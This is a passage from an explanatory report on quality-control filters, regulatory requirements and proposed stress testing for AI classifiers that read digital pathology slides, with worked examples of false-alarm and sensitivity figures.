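Software can also check for bad images before they reach the classifier. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues recommend this as a first safeguard and name HistoQC, a free program that measures properties such as brightness and sharpness and marks unusable regions. They note that the major guidelines at the time set no objective limit for focus and left pathologists to judge it by eye. Judging focus by eye is a problem for a classifier that misses tumour patches at a level of blur pathologists tolerate.

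Galen Second Read has a built-in check that measures how much tissue the slide contains and how much of it is out of focus. It gives a cancer score only if both are within set ranges, so it can treat a slide as "unreadable", an answer that a two-class model lacks.

In August 2026, the FDA cleared Aperio iQC DX, separate quality-control software from the scanner maker Leica Biosystems (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*). According to Leica's announcement, the software checks for air bubbles, pen marks, clipped tissue, missing tissue, blur and image striping while the slides are still on the scanner (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products*, 2026). Leica says that in a study with Heidelberg University, the software found up to 24% more artefacts that technicians had missed and cut hands-on review time by 69%. Users must still review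 every image.

That list includes neither stain colour nor compression. A clean, sharp slide with an unusual stain would pass this kind of check, so the check can't replace testing how the classifier responds to stain.

It could still prevent some common errors. In Paige's accuracy study, the software raised false alarms on 25 of 417 benign slides. The decision summary attributes the false alarms to blur from uneven tissue thickness, pen marks and other artefacts. The false alarm rate was 8.1% on slides from 217 outside laboratories, compared with 3.3% on slides from the laboratory whose slides Paige had used in development. The summary attributes this difference to differences in patients and slide preparation.

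A strict filter also creates work for staff by rejecting usable slides. Suppose a laboratory scans 500 slides a day and 10 of them are too blurred to use. If the filter catches nine of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, staff have to deal with about 34 rejected slides, of which 25 were fine. At five minutes each, this takes almost three hours a day. If staff find that most warnings are wrong, they may also start to ignore them.

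Rejecting slides can make the classifier look better than it is. If the filter rejects 10 of 100 cancer slides and the classifier finds 87 of the other 90, its sensitivity is 96.7% on accepted slides, but it found only 87% of all the cancer slides. Laboratories should report both figures and check whether the filter rejects certain kinds of slide more often, such as tiny biopsies. Rejected slides need a new scan or a reading without the software, and should not count as negative.

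### What regulators and professional bodies require

The FDA's rule for software that helps pathologists find suspicious areas is the most specific requirement. As published in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, it requires manufacturers to:

- name the scanner and other equipment on the label
- describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality
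- train on slides that represent the expected variety of fixation, processing and sites
- measure variation within a scanner and between scanners, operators and sites, as agreement between repeated results

The last item comes close to a fooling rate, but the rule doesn't use the term, sets no numerical limit and doesn't require tests on deliberately altered images.

Innolitics' *QPN · Software Algorithm Device To Assist Users In Digital Pathology* lists only Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read in this device class, and the FDA authorised both for the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner. The restriction to one scanner makes sense, given the differences between scanners on real slides. A laboratory with another scanner can't assume that the published results apply to it.

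Manufacturers can prepare for some changes in advance with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, but other changes may still need one.

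The slide-viewing program AISight Dx has a plan that lets its maker add scanners after testing them, according to the FDA record copied by Innolitics. Galen Second Read has no authorised plan, according to 510k Database's *K241232 Galen™ Second Read™*. A new scanner is also a bigger change for a classifier than for a viewer, because a fixed classifier can't adapt to slightly different colours as a pathologist can.

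In the European Union, the regulation on in vitro diagnostics (2017/746) requires manufacturers to demonstrate analytical performance, including repeatability and reproducibility. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, which plausibly include a change of stain or scanner. The article treats inputs designed to make a model fail separately, as a security threat. Neither law specifies a fooling rate or requires a stress test with blurred or recoloured slides.

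The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date is meant for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which should include most diagnostic classifiers.

As of late 2025, the CAP, which accredits laboratories, had no formal guideline on validating such software. Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) proposed recommendations to fill this gap in *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, and the CAP committee planned to submit a practical guide to a journal in 2026. Until then, laboratories have to work out the details themselves, although Albert reports that they must fully validate even FDA-authorised software.

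The CAP also revised the digital pathology section of its accreditation checklist in December 2025, but the changes Newitt (2026) describes concern pathologists who read slides remotely. *General Applicability of Existing College of American Pathologists Accreditation Requirements* (2025) argues that the existing rules for molecular tests can serve as general guidance for software that predicts gene variants from tissue images.

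### Should stress tests be mandatory?

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues think that stress tests with simulated artefacts may be a necessary part of clinical validation. The best argument is that ordinary validation sets contain few bad slides. If one slide in 200 has a certain kind of blur, a set of 318 slides has a one-in-five chance of containing none and will rarely contain enough to measure the blur's effect. A simulation can apply the same blur to every slide. If all manufacturers had to use the same settings, buyers could also compare products.

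The main objection to testing with simulated images is that failures on them may not predict harm to patients. *Developing Robust AI Applications for Clinical Use* argues that only a sufficiently large and representative set of real cases can prove that a model is robust. Flipped predictions on individual patches can disappear when the software combines the patch results, and a pathologist may catch the errors that remain. A simulation can also be too easy a test, because it leaves out effects such as nuclear detail lost to overstaining. If the test settings are public, manufacturers can train on them, as the MedMNIST-C results showed.

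None of the experiments described here followed patients to see whether a classifier with a lower simulated fooling rate led to fewer missed cancers. A mandatory pass mark for the fooling rate would therefore be premature. It might keep a useful product off the market or allow one that fails on real slides onto it.

Mandatory reporting is easier to defend. Regulators could require manufacturers to report the share of slides whose result changes on rescanning, with missed tumours and false alarms listed separately alongside a same-scanner control. The FDA already requires the underlying study, so the extra work would be small. Alongside these figures, manufacturers could publish results for simulated changes in stain, blur, JPEG compression and resolution at several strengths, without a pass mark. Laboratories would then know which changes to test first on their own slides, and later studies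 could check whether the simulated failures match the errors pathologists find.
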